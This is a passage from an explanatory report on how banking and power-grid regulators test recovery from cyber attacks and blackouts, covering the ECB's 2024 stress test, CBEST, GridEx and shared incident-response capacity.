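Authorities elsewhere are asking for much the same. *When machines attack* finds that they want faster patching and recovery, boards that treat cyber risk as their own responsibility, and supervisors who look at suppliers as well as banks. The authorities adjust their demands to a firm's size. Hong Kong is developing a test of banks' ability to respond and recover, and Germany has set up inspections that take far less time than a full review. Australia's bank supervisor warns that a foreign government's decision about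 an AI provider could itself interrupt a critical service.

Most of these measures concern what a single firm should do. The joint groups that Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have set up mainly exchange information and develop guidance. Their work is useful, and an early warning could keep some of the 30 firms in the example from needing a team, but the groups don't add any teams.

### What stress tests and exercises have covered

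In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover if an attack got past every defence and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and provide evidence of it. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them, for example by making sure they could meet their own recovery targets and by assessing their dependence on outside suppliers. It didn't publish results for individual banks, so customers can't tell which ones did badly.

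Every bank faced the same scenario, but each answered separately and could assume that its specialists would be available and that the banks it exchanges payments with were working. The test was therefore a good check of the data-loading step in a bank's own plan, but a poor check of what happens when everyone rebuilds in the same week.

Britain's CBEST programme is more realistic in another way, because professional testers attack a firm's live systems with the methods of real criminals and spies. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the 2025 review of these tests found weak detection was common. Weak detection affects recovery too, because the longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the older the last clean backup is. But CBEST tests one firm at a time, and the regulators publish only general lessons.

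Adrian and colleagues want exercises in which several institutions and a shared provider fail at the same time. They also want these exercises to include the financial consequences, such as banks running short of cash during a long outage or selling assets cheaply to raise some. Cyber exercises now often end once computers are working again, while financial stress tests often assume no such failure. The G7's planned tabletop exercises could combine the two, but because they are discussions, they wouldn't reveal whether backups are readable.

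Regulators could quickly and cheaply check whether firms rely on the same responders by asking 30 firms which specialists they would call after an attack. If 20 of them name the same company and it has five teams, it would not have enough teams to help them all at once.

The power industry has practised responding to simultaneous failures for longer. Every two years the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities respond to coordinated cyber and physical attacks across the continent. About 250 organisations took part in 2023. The corporation publishes the lessons but, again, not how individual companies performed. Participants make decisions and phone calls, but they don't rebuild damaged controllers.

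Real blackouts provide stronger evidence. Spain and Portugal lost almost all power on 28 April 2025, without a cyber attack, and restored nearly all of it by early the next morning. Engineers began with plants that can start without outside electricity, used them to start others and reconnected the grid piece by piece. They could do this because their control systems still worked. If an attack like the one in Poland hit hundreds of sites, crews might first have to visit each substation to replace or reset its controller.

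By the end of 2026, Great Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand within five days. Other services have to plan around those times. If a bank's data centre has fuel for three days and is in one of the last districts to get power back, it will be down for two days even if nobody has attacked the bank.
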